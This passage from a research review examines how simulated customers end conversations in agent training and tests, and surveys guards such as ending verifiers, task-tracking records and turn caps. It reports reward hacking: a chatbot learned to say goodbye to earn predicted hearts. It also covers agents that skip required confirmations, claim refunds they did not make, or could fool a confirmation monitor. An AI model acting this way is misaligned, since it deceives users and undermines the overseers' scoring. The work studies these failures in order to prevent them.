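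Two existing methods could be adapted to provide a substitute. The program could continue the conversation several times from the point where it was cut off and average the results, much as *CollabLLM* does to value a reply. This would use extra computation, which the cap was meant to save. Or it could use the average result of other attempts that reached a similar point. Bao and colleagues calculate such an average to give credit to individual turns, though they don't propose it for capped conversations. Both estimates would also depend on the simulator. If it often ends the conversation when it says "yes", the estimates will be too low for a conversation that needs only one more confirmation to succeed.

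The case where Dana and the agent keep thanking each other needs separate treatment because the refund is already complete when the cap ends the conversation. Giving every capped attempt 0 would penalise an agent that did its job but had a customer who wouldn't leave. The ordinary end-state check would give this attempt 1, which is fairer but doesn't discourage the pointless exchange. The check would still give 0 to an agent that looped without making the refund, but on a task where the right answer is to change nothing, an agent could loop until the cap and score 1.

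Papers on training with simulated users often don't make clear how they score conversations that reach the turn limit. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cap conversations at 30 turns but don't explain how they score those that get there. Their rule gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, which suggests that a finished refund would count even without a stop signal, but their software might treat it differently. Their conversations averaged 21 to 23 turns, so some probably reached the cap, unless the average counts turns differently.

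In Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *MIMESIS*, a training conversation continues until it meets the task's stopping condition or reaches a turn limit. The training objective uses one reward for the whole conversation and has no separate term for conversations that the limit cut off. Qian and colleagues limit conversations to 16 turns and add up the points earned. The limit probably mattered less in their tests, because even the most persistent model earned its last points after 6.6 turns on average.

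## What trained agents have been seen to do with endings

An agent trained with a simulated customer could learn to avoid questions that give the customer a chance to leave, or to bring on an early ending when that increases its reward. So far this is mostly an inference from how training works. The clearest case of a model learning to end conversations used rewards from real users, not a simulator. Nobody reported how conversations ended in the clearest case of an agent overfitting to a simulator.

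### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions, which Meta calls Love Reactions. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

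Because hearts are so rare, they trained a smaller model to predict them from a million past messages and used its predictions as a reward. This seemed a reasonable substitute for real reactions, since the average prediction across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. For each prompt, the training program sampled four replies and updated the model on the one it selected. They then randomly assigned Meta AI's users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

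| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The aggressive version received about 280 more hearts per million prompts than the baseline, far too many to explain by chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain (p = 0.034). The significance test treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

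Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?" at the end of a reply) as the baseline. Average reply length barely changed. In one printed comparison, a user greets the chatbot, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another conversation, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says "bye" every turn.

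Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version and recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate one. But more than half of the rise in "bye" had already appeared at the moderate weight, and so had the drop in follow-up questions. Someone who read transcripts looking only for absurd goodbyes would therefore miss much of the change.

The habit probably came from mistaking a correlation for a cause. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A person who has enjoyed a conversation may put a heart on its last message, which is often a goodbye. A model that learns from these reactions can then score a goodbye highly even when the conversation has barely begun.

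The goodbyes can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million than the baseline. If each had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, together they would have earned about 21 more hearts than usual, out of a gain of 280. Even that estimate is probably too high, because users presumably like an unwanted goodbye less than a timely one. Han and colleagues attribute most of the visible change to a more cheerful tone. So the model learned to close conversations more often because the predicted signal rewarded it, although this did little to increase the real signal.

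It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an agent like Dana's. Han and colleagues rewarded the chatbot for individual replies, so it didn't lose any later reward by saying goodbye too early. Under an end-state check, an agent that says goodbye before making the refund gets no reward. The closer parallel is an agent rewarded for the customer's satisfaction, since a satisfied customer's thanks also tend to come at the end.

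The habit could do more damage with a simulator, though. Meta's users could ignore an unwanted goodbye and keep typing, but a simulated customer might answer it with a stop signal, which would end the episode.

### An agent that overfitted to its simulated customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the customer and tested directly for what they call user-simulator hacking. They generated customer-service tasks with databases that enforce the business rules by blocking forbidden changes. The reward depends on how closely the database matches the required one.

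Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the user simulator's temperature set to either 0.1, which makes its replies nearly repeatable, or 1.0, and kept everything else the same. They tested the agents on τ²-bench at intervals during training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

| | Simulator at 0.1 in training | Simulator at 1.0 in training |
|---|---|---|
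| Training reward | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stays high | No decline |
| Tested with GPT-4.1 | Rises, then falls; retail peaks around steps 600–700 | Stable or improving, and ends higher |

Zeng and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the scores, so the exact size of the decline is hard to give. They describe the decline in retail as sharp.

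The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, because a predictable customer may be easier to serve and may make fewer random mistakes, including leaving at the wrong moment. The decline with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence. After about step 700, further training made the agent worse at serving an unfamiliar customer in retail, while its results with the familiar one did not decline.

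Even so, the agent may not have exploited anything in particular. It could have adapted so closely to DeepSeek's phrasing that it misinterpreted GPT-4.1's. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents can learn wording that draws extra hints or more favourable replies from a simulator, but they give these as examples of what could happen and don't print a conversation in which their agent did it.

None of the suggested exploits concerns endings. An episode could end in three ways: the simulator sent the stop string, the conversation strayed too far from the task to recover, or the turns ran out. The curves combine all three. The prompt tells the simulator to send the stop string as a separate message, which should prevent it from ending the conversation in the same message as a "yes". An early exit would seldom have earned the agent a reward, because the tasks are built around changes the agent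 has to make.

Endings could still have contributed. At a temperature of 0.1, a phrase that makes the simulated customer leave early will do so almost every time, so training can quickly teach the agent to avoid it. At 1.0, the customer might leave on one attempt and stay on the next, so the training signal would be noisier. An agent that had adapted to when DeepSeek leaves might also do badly with GPT-4.1, which leaves at other moments. Testing this would require comparing how conversations ended before and after the peak.

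The result also affects how to read the paper's best score. The main 32-billion-parameter agent completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both its training and this test. Several of the competing models in the paper's results were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer instead. Zeng and colleagues did use a temperature of 1.0 for the agent's training run, the setting that held up better in their comparison.

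### Conversation length during training

If training taught agents to end conversations early, conversations should get shorter as the reward rises. The few available turn counts don't show this clearly. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, the average number of turns rose and then levelled off, and agents transferred customers to human staff less often. That counts against the claim that training with a simulated customer generally makes agents hand over difficult cases. Kantharuban and Mueller found unnecessary transfers, but in a finished model, so their results don't show what caused them. Zeng and colleagues report turn counts pooled over the whole of training, so the figures can't show a trend.

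Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that training shortens conversations, in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks with DeepSeek-V3 as the customer, and tested them on τ²-bench's airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer. In one task, a flattering customer wants to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the agent took 56 turns and 27 minutes, passed the wrong details to its tools and failed. After training, it took 28 turns and less than ten minutes, and the database matched the required state.

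This looks like real efficiency, because the agent did the job with a customer it hadn't trained with, and the untrained agent had wasted many turns summarising the same reservations. But the turn counts come from a single task, chosen to illustrate the improvement. Across the whole airline test, the larger of the two models improved from 58.0% to 69.5% over 200 conversations. The smaller one went from 63.8% to 66.7%, which could easily be chance.

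Modecrua and colleagues say that the trained agent cut "redundant summarization and confirmation steps", but the printed extract suggests that some of the confirmations may not have been redundant. The agent looks up a reservation at turn 11 and cancels one at turn 13. If turn 12 is the result of the look-up, as the numbering suggests, the customer had no chance to approve the cancellation in between. Under τ²-bench's shop rules, that would be a violation unless the customer had already approved the details, though the database would look the same with or without that approval.

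If the agent did skip a confirmation, one possible reason is that the simulated customer tended to end the conversation when it said "yes". Another is that the end-state check gives no credit for asking.

Their method also favours speed, because its full version discounts the final result by 10% for each turn between an action and the end of the conversation. The preference was more explicit in older systems. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), an agent that helps a user find an entry in a database loses 0.1 points per turn "to encourage short sessions". It earns 2 points if the right entry is first in its results and 1.6 if it is second, so moving the entry from second to first is worth up to four more turns.

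A reward can also encourage longer conversations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) has a simulated user predict after each turn how likely it is to leave, and the agent gets a higher reward for lowering that probability. The paper warns that agents trained to hold a user's interest may ask meaningless, repetitive questions or otherwise force the conversation to continue. An agent that exploited the simulator under such a reward would have longer conversations, so checking whether turn counts fall is not a reliable way to detect exploitation.

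### Telling efficiency from exploitation

To find out why conversations became shorter, developers could save copies of the agent during training and test each one on the same new tasks, once with the training simulator and once with people. They would score both sets of conversations with an end-state check and count how often the agent got the confirmations its rules require.

| Reason for shorter conversations | Success with training simulator | Success with people | Required confirmations |
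|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wasted steps | Holds or rises | Holds or rises | Unchanged |
| Skipping steps that the reward ignores | Holds or rises | Little change | Fall |
| Exploiting when the simulator leaves | Rises | Falls, or rises less | May fall |

The hypothetical agent described earlier, which stops asking for confirmation because simulated customers sometimes leave when it asks, belongs in the last row. Testers should also report results separately for tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because a gain on those tasks could hide a loss on refunds and exchanges.

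Training reward can rise without any benefit to people, so tests with people matter. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a general chat assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model further trained on messages people had written to chatbots. Model judges supplied the reward, and 283 people then compared the assistants.

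The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards than before training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. An automatic benchmark put the first assistant's win rate over the untrained one at 55.4%, an improvement that the people in the study did not notice.

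Suh and colleagues' experiment is a good model for the test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of endings. The two simulators differed in how they wrote, what they asked for, and possibly when they left. Conversations ended when the simulator sent an end token or after five exchanges, and the assistants had no order or booking to complete.

Testing an agent with a second simulator costs less than testing it with people, and can also show whether it does worse with users unlike the simulator it trained with. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with a simulator trained on people's messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with the role-playing ones. Phan and colleagues ran a larger test, with nine simulated users that the agents had not met in training. Agents trained with the team's purpose-built simulator averaged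 29.54 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine users.

Such tests are better at ranking agents than at predicting how well they will do with people. Phan and colleagues also had one fixed agent handle τ-bench tasks, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models as the customer. The tests are therefore useful for tracking whether an agent improves or declines over training, not for judging it by its score at any one point.

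A second simulator may also share the first one's faults. In Barres and colleagues' review, GPT-4.1 sometimes left the conversation straight after confirming. If an agent had learned to avoid asking for confirmation because its training simulator left on "yes", GPT-4.1 might reward the same habit and hide the problem. Testers would need to check when a second simulator leaves before using it.

Even a clear decline with another customer wouldn't prove that endings were responsible, since changing the customer changes much else. A more precise test would keep the training simulator but have a person decide when each conversation is over. If the agent's success fell only when the simulator chose the ending, the simulator would be ending conversations too early. If that drop grew or shrank during training, the agent's behaviour would be changing how often this happened. The test could therefore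 show an agent learning either to cause early endings or to avoid them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 50%, the test with people would need nearly 400 conversations with each of two saved copies of the agent. That is nearly 800 in total, compared with the 483 human conversations that Kantharuban and Mueller used. A large developer could afford the test, though probably only at a few points in training.

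## Guards against wrong endings, 2025 to 2026

Developers have tried to prevent wrong endings, or to catch them before they affect the score, so that agents don't learn from them. Most of these guards make one kind of wrong ending rarer but risk causing another. Developers have tried them mainly on agents that were already trained, so their effect on training is uncertain.

### Rules in the simulator's prompt

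The easiest guard to add is a clearer instruction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* used Claude Opus 4.5 as the customer in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with extra rules about when to end the conversation. The rules explain that consent doesn't complete a task. The customer can't use any of the three stop tokens in a message that asks a question, or that approves or requests an action the agent still has to take. If the agent promises an action or a transfer, the customer must wait until the agent confirms that it has happened.

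If they had followed these rules, Yusuf would not have sent a stop string after his second "yes", and the telecom customers would not have accepted a transfer and left before the agent called the tool. The new rules help less when a customer leaves something unsaid. Dana would break none of them if she heard that her return was set up and left without mentioning her new address.

The researchers used the new rules in every conversation, 1,968 with a monitor that blocks forbidden tool calls and 1,968 without it, so the experiment can't show how well the rules work. They wanted to reduce the variation in success that premature exits cause. This was sensible, because a monitor that makes the agent ask for confirmation also gives the customer more chances to leave, which could have made the monitor look worse than it was.

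Measuring the effect of the rules would take little compute. Developers could take saved conversations up to the point where the agent asks for confirmation, have the simulator write only its next message under the old and new prompts, and count the stop strings. The review of τ²-bench's retail conversations found a rate of 6%. If the new prompt cut that to 1%, a little over 200 replies with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

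The rules don't prevent false success, because the simulated customer can take "Your refund is on its way" as a report of an outcome even if the agent hasn't issued one. An agent's score under the new rules also isn't comparable with scores from the original prompt, because the customer caused some of the earlier failures by ending the conversation too early.

The prompts from Lee and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues both require the customer to send the stop signal as a separate message. A program could enforce this, even when the simulator disobeys, by ignoring any stop string that arrives with other text. The agent would then always get another turn after a "yes", and no model would have to judge whether the conversation was over. John Smith, who wrote his stop marker after "Have a wonderful day!", would have to send one more message, which does little harm. But the program couldn't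 prevent a customer from answering "Shall I go ahead?" with the stop string alone.

### Checking the ending before it counts

A more flexible guard lets the simulator request to end the conversation and has another model approve or reject the request. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built one in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* for simulated customers who are impatient, go off topic, send half-finished messages or ask for services that don't exist. They wanted these customers to be difficult without making the task impossible.

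Their software splits the customer's goal into pieces of information and marks each piece as the customer mentions it. Dana's pieces might be the kettle, the refund to her card and her new address. If the simulator tries to end the conversation with a piece missing, another model call adds that piece to the message and the conversation continues. Once the customer has mentioned everything, an ending verifier checks whether this is a reasonable point to leave. If it isn't, the software deletes the stop string and keeps the rest of the message.

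In their example, the agent lists the details of a flight booking for Olivia Gonzalez and asks her to confirm. She replies, "Yes, please go ahead and proceed with the booking", and adds the stop string. Once the string is removed, her reply is an ordinary "yes", and the agent can make the booking. The software doesn't have to repeat the conversation or write a new reply.

A verifier can remove the bias against asking for confirmation without being very accurate. In the earlier invented example, 15% of customers left when the agent asked, and training penalised asking if more than 11.4% left. A verifier that caught a quarter of those exits would bring the exit rate just below that threshold. If asking improved results by only two points, say from 70% to 72%, the verifier would have to catch more than 80% of the exits.

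The verifier only acts when the simulator tries to end the conversation, so it can't stop an endless exchange of thanks. It can even cause one if it mistakes a finished conversation for an unfinished one and rejects every goodbye until the agent reaches its limit of 30 steps. Shim and colleagues count a task still unsolved at the limit as a failure. An agent that had already made the right booking could therefore fail if it changed something during the extra turns.

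A verifier that could see the tool calls could detect false success, as when the agent promised Dana a refund without making one. But if it kept her in the conversation, she would be acting on information that a real customer doesn't have, and the agent would get an undeserved second chance. For training, it seems better to let her leave and score the agent 0. So the verifier should stop customers from leaving while an honest agent is still working, but let them leave if they believe a false claim.

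Shim and colleagues also removed the transfer tool from τ-bench because agents too often ended conversations with difficult customers by transferring them to a human. They dropped the eight tasks where a transfer was the right answer. These changes make the test easier to interpret, but an agent trained in the same setting could never learn when a transfer is appropriate.

### Deciding to leave before speaking

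*UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) is a toolkit for testing systems that recommend items such as films. Before each message, one of its simulators uses a separate prompt to decide whether to continue the conversation. If so, it uses a second prompt to write the message. If not, the software sends a standard closing line.

This customer can't say "yes" and leave in the same message, but it can still leave without saying "yes". Before every message, the model also decides whether to stop, so small error rates add up. If it wrongly chose to stop 2% of the time, a customer who should send ten messages would have nine chances to leave early and would do so in about 17% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁹). The ending verifier runs only when the customer tries to leave, so it needs far fewer model calls.

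The decision to stop also depends on what the model knows. According to Bernard and Balog, the stopping prompt contains a task description, an optional persona and the conversation so far. The prompt for writing messages also includes what the user is looking for and wants to find out. If the stopping prompt really leaves this out, the model has to guess from the conversation whether the user has any questions left. Dana could lose her refund if the model stops too soon, though a user choosing a film would lose little.

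### Ending conversations that have run their course

Other systems have software end the conversation in case the simulated customer never does. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) generated 45,000 conversations between simulated clients and advisers. After a set number of turns, a model starts checking the most recent part of the conversation for signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye, and ends the conversation if it finds them. Otherwise, the conversation ends after 25 turns per speaker.

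This suits conversations about worries or legal problems, where the adviser has nothing to do after the last message. In a shop, it would repeat the fault that Sekulić and colleagues found in ConvLab2, where the conversation ended when the customer said thanks, before they could book a hotel. For example, a customer might say "Yes, please, and thanks for all your help!", which contains a sign of closure, before the agent has processed the return. Because the model reads only recent turns, it could also miss an early request that the agent forgot.

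The orchestrator in *DischargeBench* has stricter conditions. It marks a session complete only when the educator, the model under test, has covered every required part of the discharge instructions and both sides have said goodbye. The ten-turn minimum also applies. These rules should prevent most early endings, but they also make it harder for a weak educator to finish. If the educator never mentions the follow-up appointment, for example, the session can run to the 100-turn cap.

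The requirement to cover every topic can't be very strict in practice. The best educator covered only about 70% of a weighted checklist of discharge topics, so either many sessions ended some other way or the orchestrator counted a topic as covered when details were missing.

A minimum number of turns on its own would do little to prevent wrong endings in customer service conversations. A customer who leaves after saying "yes" has typically already given a name, an order number and the details of the request, so a ten-turn minimum may already have been met. In a simple return that takes fewer than ten turns, the minimum would force the customer and the agent to keep talking after they had finished.

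### Keeping track of what the customer still wants

A simulated customer may leave early because the simulator has lost track of the task. Teja, Talur and colleagues tested this with 500 long travel-booking tasks in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026). A customer might have to book a hotel, then a train, then a restaurant table at a time that depends on when the train arrives. For each booking, the customer tries a list of options in order, such as five car models for a taxi, and moves on once one is available. The software fixes in advance which requests will succeed, so nearly every departure from the plan is the simulator's mistake.

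ReUST, the proposed remedy, has the simulator fill in a short record before each message, listing the current task, what it has tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. With Qwen3 235B as the customer and an assistant that reported only success or failure, failed tasks fell from 137 to 34 out of 500.

Early termination also fell, from 136 cases to 34. However, the model that labelled the errors found it in almost every failed conversation, at about one case per failure both without ReUST (136/137) and with it (34/34). No person checked the labels. Teja and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to the overall drop in failures and don't claim a separate effect on endings. Goal drift, where the customer skips a step or tries options in the wrong order, fell from 1.1 cases per failed conversation to 0.65. ReUST seems to have helped customers finish the plan by keeping them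 on it.

Other ways of helping the simulator remember show that the details of the record matter.

| What the simulator did before each message | Tasks completed as planned |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 72.6% |
| Reread the full goal | 64.2% |
| Wrote a summary of progress | 80.0% |
| Recorded options tried and left, without outcomes | 35.0% |
| Used ReUST | 93.2% |

The fourth method caused a kind of non-termination because its record showed which options were left but not whether the last one tried had worked. In 252 of the 500 conversations, the customer got a taxi and then kept asking for the other car models. A checklist that keeps a customer from leaving too early can therefore also prolong the conversation after the customer's request has been met. Shim and colleagues' list of pieces carries a similar risk if the software requires a backup plan even after the agent has met the customer's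 first choice.

ReUST also needs a capable simulator. ReUST raised the largest model's completion rate from 84.6% to 97.4%, but lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's from 25.2% to 16.8%. Developers who want a small, cheap simulator for thousands of training conversations might make it worse by having it keep records.

### The agenda returns

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the agenda that Schatzmann and colleagues used in 2007, but has a language model manage it. A program turns the customer's instructions into a stack of tasks. At each turn, the model can add an item to the top of the stack, remove the top item, change an item or leave the stack unchanged. It then writes the customer's message given the updated stack.

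For Dana, the stack would hold her refund and her new address. When the agent asks for her order number, the model adds that question to the top, answers it and removes it. It handles the agent's request for her approval the same way. The refund should stay on the stack until the agent reports that the return is set up. If the model removes the refund along with the approval request, Dana will still leave too early, though a developer could find the mistake in the stack, as with the older agendas.

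Zheng and colleagues compared ARGUS with the standard τ²-bench simulator on corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, with each of six language models playing the customer. A judge model scored how well the customer followed its instructions, stayed consistent, pursued its goals and kept to the required format. The table shows the average change across the six models.

| | Customer's behaviour score | Agent's task success |
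|---|---|---|
| Retail | +17 points | +12 points |
| Airline | +11 points | −2 points |

The small drop in airline success could be chance. Another possible explanation is that some customers used to forget a request or leave, which helped the agent because it can pass many airline tasks by doing nothing. A customer who stays and keeps asking for a forbidden refund gives the agent more chances to grant it. If so, the lower score is a sign that the guard is working, and developers shouldn't choose a guard by how much it raises success.

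These scores cover much more than endings, and the same Qwen model played the agent and judged the customer. Zheng and colleagues also trained small models to use the agenda, but as simulators, not as agents.

### Repeating bad conversations

When prevention fails, developers can discard a bad conversation and rerun it. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark of hospital records, the validator's explanation of the error goes into the simulator's instructions for the next attempt. A simulator that left before asking for a double-check should then ask for one. But each failed attempt adds warnings to the instructions, so the simulator may behave differently on the fourth attempt than on the first. For example, after several warnings about leaving early, it might stay too long.

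Lee and colleagues repeat a conversation whenever the customer made a mistake, whether or not the agent succeeded. Reviewing only failures would miss conversations that counted as successes only because of the customer's mistake. In the earlier airline example, premature stops raised the agent's score from 60% to 66%. A review of failures would catch none of those stops and leave the score at 66%, while a perfect review of all conversations would return it to 60%.

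Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, need such a review even more, because they search for simulated customers who make the agent fail. For each task, their program rewrites the simulator's tactics over several rounds and keeps the versions with which the agent completes the fewest parts of the task. The part of the simulator that follows these tactics also decides when to leave, so the easiest way for it to make the agent fail would be to end the conversation early.

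To rule out such tricks, model judges check that the customer supplied all the information the agent needed. They also check that the customer was natural, consistent and not too repetitive, kept the conversation moving and pursued the assigned goal. The search subtracts 5 points for an invalid conversation and adds only 1 when the agent fails completely, so a trick that the judges catch lowers the score.

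The list doesn't explicitly include whether the agent still needed a turn. A customer who has supplied all the information and leaves on a polite "yes" passes the information check, and may pass the others too unless a judge decides that leaving contradicts the goal. Because the search rewards whatever makes the agent fail, early exits could become a regular tactic even if the judges miss them only occasionally. With the optimised customers, two of the three agents failed at least one of four attempts at every retail task. Early exits may explain some of that decline, and counting the messages that contain both "yes" and a stop string would help to check.

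Reviews can also reject good conversations. Shim and colleagues repeated any conversation in which a judge found that the customer hadn't mentioned every part of the goal. The judge rejected 37 of the 1,230 conversations they checked. In 18 of these, the customer had mentioned everything, but the judge failed, for example, to match "Visa" to the credit card. In another 10, mentioning the missing part would have been unnatural, often because it was a backup plan that the customer no longer needed. In the last 9, the missing part was background, such as a remark about getting into gaming. The review therefore seems to have removed few, if any, conversations in which the customer had made the task impossible.

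A simulated customer who wants a particular flight, or else the earliest one the next day, will mention the second only if the agent says it can't book the first. If the software repeats the conversation until the customer has mentioned both, it discards attempts in which the agent books the first flight and may keep one in which the agent wrongly says that flight is unavailable. Shim and colleagues defend this filter by saying that these instructions are meant to test what happens when the backup becomes relevant. That is reasonable for a test, but in training the filter could remove the best attempts.

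### When discarding episodes rewards a bad habit

Discarding an episode is harmless if the bad ending was unrelated to the agent's behaviour, but if that behaviour made the ending more likely, discarding the episode hides the harm. The invented figures below compare two pairs of habits, where one habit in each pair is to ask an extra question and the other is not to ask it. The first pair comes from the earlier example of asking for confirmation.

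| Agent's habit | Success if the customer stays | Customers who leave early | Score if exits count as failures | Score if exits are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation | 70% | 15% | 59.5% | 70% |
| Acts without asking | 62% | 0% | 62% | 62% |
| Asks for every detail twice | 80% | 40% | 48% | 80% |
| Asks for every detail once | 70% | 5% | 66.5% | 70% |

In the first pair, if real customers would stay after saying "yes" and the exits are purely the simulator's error, discarding the exits is right, because it removes the error and training then favours asking for confirmation.

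In the second pair, the agent makes fewer mistakes if it asks for every detail twice, but 40% of customers get fed up and leave. If real people would leave just as often, asking twice helps only 48% of customers, while asking once helps 66.5%. But if a reviewer labels the exits as simulator errors and discards them, asking twice scores 80% and asking once scores 70%. Training would then make the agent more repetitive, because the data would no longer include the customers who left.

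Both pairs can produce similar transcripts, in which the agent asks a question and the customer leaves. To choose the right treatment, developers need to know whether real customers would have stayed. A validator that only checks the simulator against its instructions can't determine this, because the instructions may not specify how much repetition a customer will tolerate.

The agent can affect how many conversations a review rejects. Sharma and colleagues tested three agents with one of Shim and colleagues' emotional customers on τ-bench's retail tasks, using the same model to play the customer each time. On the first attempt, 92% to 94% of the conversations with two of the agents were valid, but only 46% of those with GPT-5.4 Nano were. Sharma and colleagues discarded the invalid conversations and retried each task until they had five valid ones, up to a limit of 15 retries.

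GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in 37.6% of its valid conversations with the emotional customer and 26.8% of those with the standard one. It would be surprising if an angry customer were easier to serve. The conversations this agent handled worst may also have been the most likely to become invalid, so the retries replaced them with better ones. This explanation is unproven, because chance could account for part of the difference and the published rates aren't broken down by validity check. Developers who trained an agent on only the valid conversations would have discarded more than half of its first attempts.

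Reporting the discarded conversations would make this bias easier to see. DischargeBench still scores sessions that its orchestrator ended early, and compares the rate of bad endings across educators and types of patient. In training, developers could plot the share of discarded episodes over time. With the figures in the second pair above, that share would rise from 5% to 40% as the agent learned to ask twice, while its score on the remaining episodes improved.

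It helps to repair as little of a conversation as possible. DischargeBench's orchestrator can discard a single patient message and request another, and Shim and colleagues' verifier deletes only the stop string, so both keep everything the agent did in the record. But a repair can still hide the agent's fault. If the agent asks the same question for the fourth time and the verifier keeps the customer in the conversation, the agent again escapes the consequences.

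### Guards while the agent is learning

Most of these guards have been used in tests, and *SPASM* used its detector when generating conversations. Shim and colleagues trained small agents with cooperative customers and found that the agents improved much less with difficult ones, but this concerned the customers' manner, not how the conversations ended. Zeng and colleagues required a separate stop message throughout training, so their results don't show what difference the requirement made. Measuring that would mean training the same agent with and without it.

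Teja and colleagues' tests give the best hint of what a guard could change. Without ReUST, the simulated customer finished 62.8% of tasks when the assistant said only which booking had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when it repeated the details of the attempt, which helped the simulator keep track of what it had already tried. An agent trained with this customer would learn to repeat every detail because that keeps the customer from giving up, though a person with a good memory might find it tedious. With ReUST, the customer finished 96.0% of tasks with the assistant that named only the booking and 94.2% with the one that repeated the details, so an agent would have almost nothing to gain from repeating them.

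Developers can also protect good habits directly by blocking an agent that skips a required step. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* blocked 27 tool calls for lack of confirmation in 1,368 retail conversations. In two conversations without the monitor, the agent changed a customer's address without asking first and still earned full marks. An agent trained under the monitor could no longer gain by skipping the question, but it would fail more episodes when customers end the conversation as they say "yes", so the monitor also needs a guard against that ending.

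An agent could also learn to satisfy the monitor without properly consulting the customer. The airline rules accept any confirmation from earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. An agent could therefore collect one "yes" at the start and then make any change the other rules allow. Under the stricter retail rules, an earlier "yes" counts only if the agent's proposal named the order and matched the change.

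## Teaching simulators when to stop, 2025 to 2026

Most of these guards leave the model that plays the user unchanged. Three projects from October 2025 and October 2026 instead train that model to behave more like a person or to follow its brief more closely. These aims can conflict over when to end a conversation, because people sometimes leave before the agent has had a fair chance to finish.

### Learning from people who left

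*Flipping the Dialogue* trained its simulator, UserLM-8b, on WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Ivey and colleagues also used. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the person wanted, without the details. UserLM-8b learned to write each of the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to write a special end token after the assistant's last reply.

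Kong and colleagues had tried something similar but attached their END tag to the person's last message. UserLM-8b instead learns to write the token after the reply to that message. A simulated customer trained this way would say "Yes, please", read the agent's answer and only then decide whether to leave, so the agent would have time to make the refund.

People in the training data left quickly. The 343,951 training conversations became 1,047,930 examples, and the last example in each conversation is an ending. If opening messages are excluded, people left after about 49% of the assistant's replies. That figure includes people who asked one question and left once it was answered.

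The researchers tested the endings on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations between people and language models, by checking whether the simulator wrote the end token where the real person had left. They used the F1 score, as Ivey and colleagues did, here on a scale from 0 to 100. UserLM-8b scored 63.5 and a smaller version 56.8. GPT-4o scored 1.38, although it was prompted to write the end token once the user seemed to have what they wanted. A score that low means it almost certainly found fewer than 1% of the real endings. GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3. It was usually right when it ended a conversation, but it seldom ended one.

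UserLM-8b is clearly better at this than the prompted models, but its score is harder to interpret because it again depends on how common endings are. If a third of the replies in PRISM were the last in their conversation, a program that always stopped would score 50. The test also measures only whether the simulator stops when the person did. If someone gave up after a bad answer, a simulator that asked again would be marked wrong.

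### Why the researchers switched the endings off

When the researchers used UserLM-8b to simulate people with maths and programming problems, they set the probability of the end token to zero. They also banned certain opening words, limited the length of messages and filtered out verbatim repetitions. They say they needed these four guardrails because the model is small and its replies are noisy, so unfiltered conversations weren't good enough for the experiment. They expect a larger model to need less help.

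The tasks suggest a more specific reason for barring the simulator from ending conversations. Each problem is split into three to eight pieces of information that the user is supposed to reveal gradually. If the simulator had a 50% chance of leaving after each reply, as people did in the training data, only one conversation in eight would reach a fourth user message, and the assistant would often lack information it needed to solve the problem.

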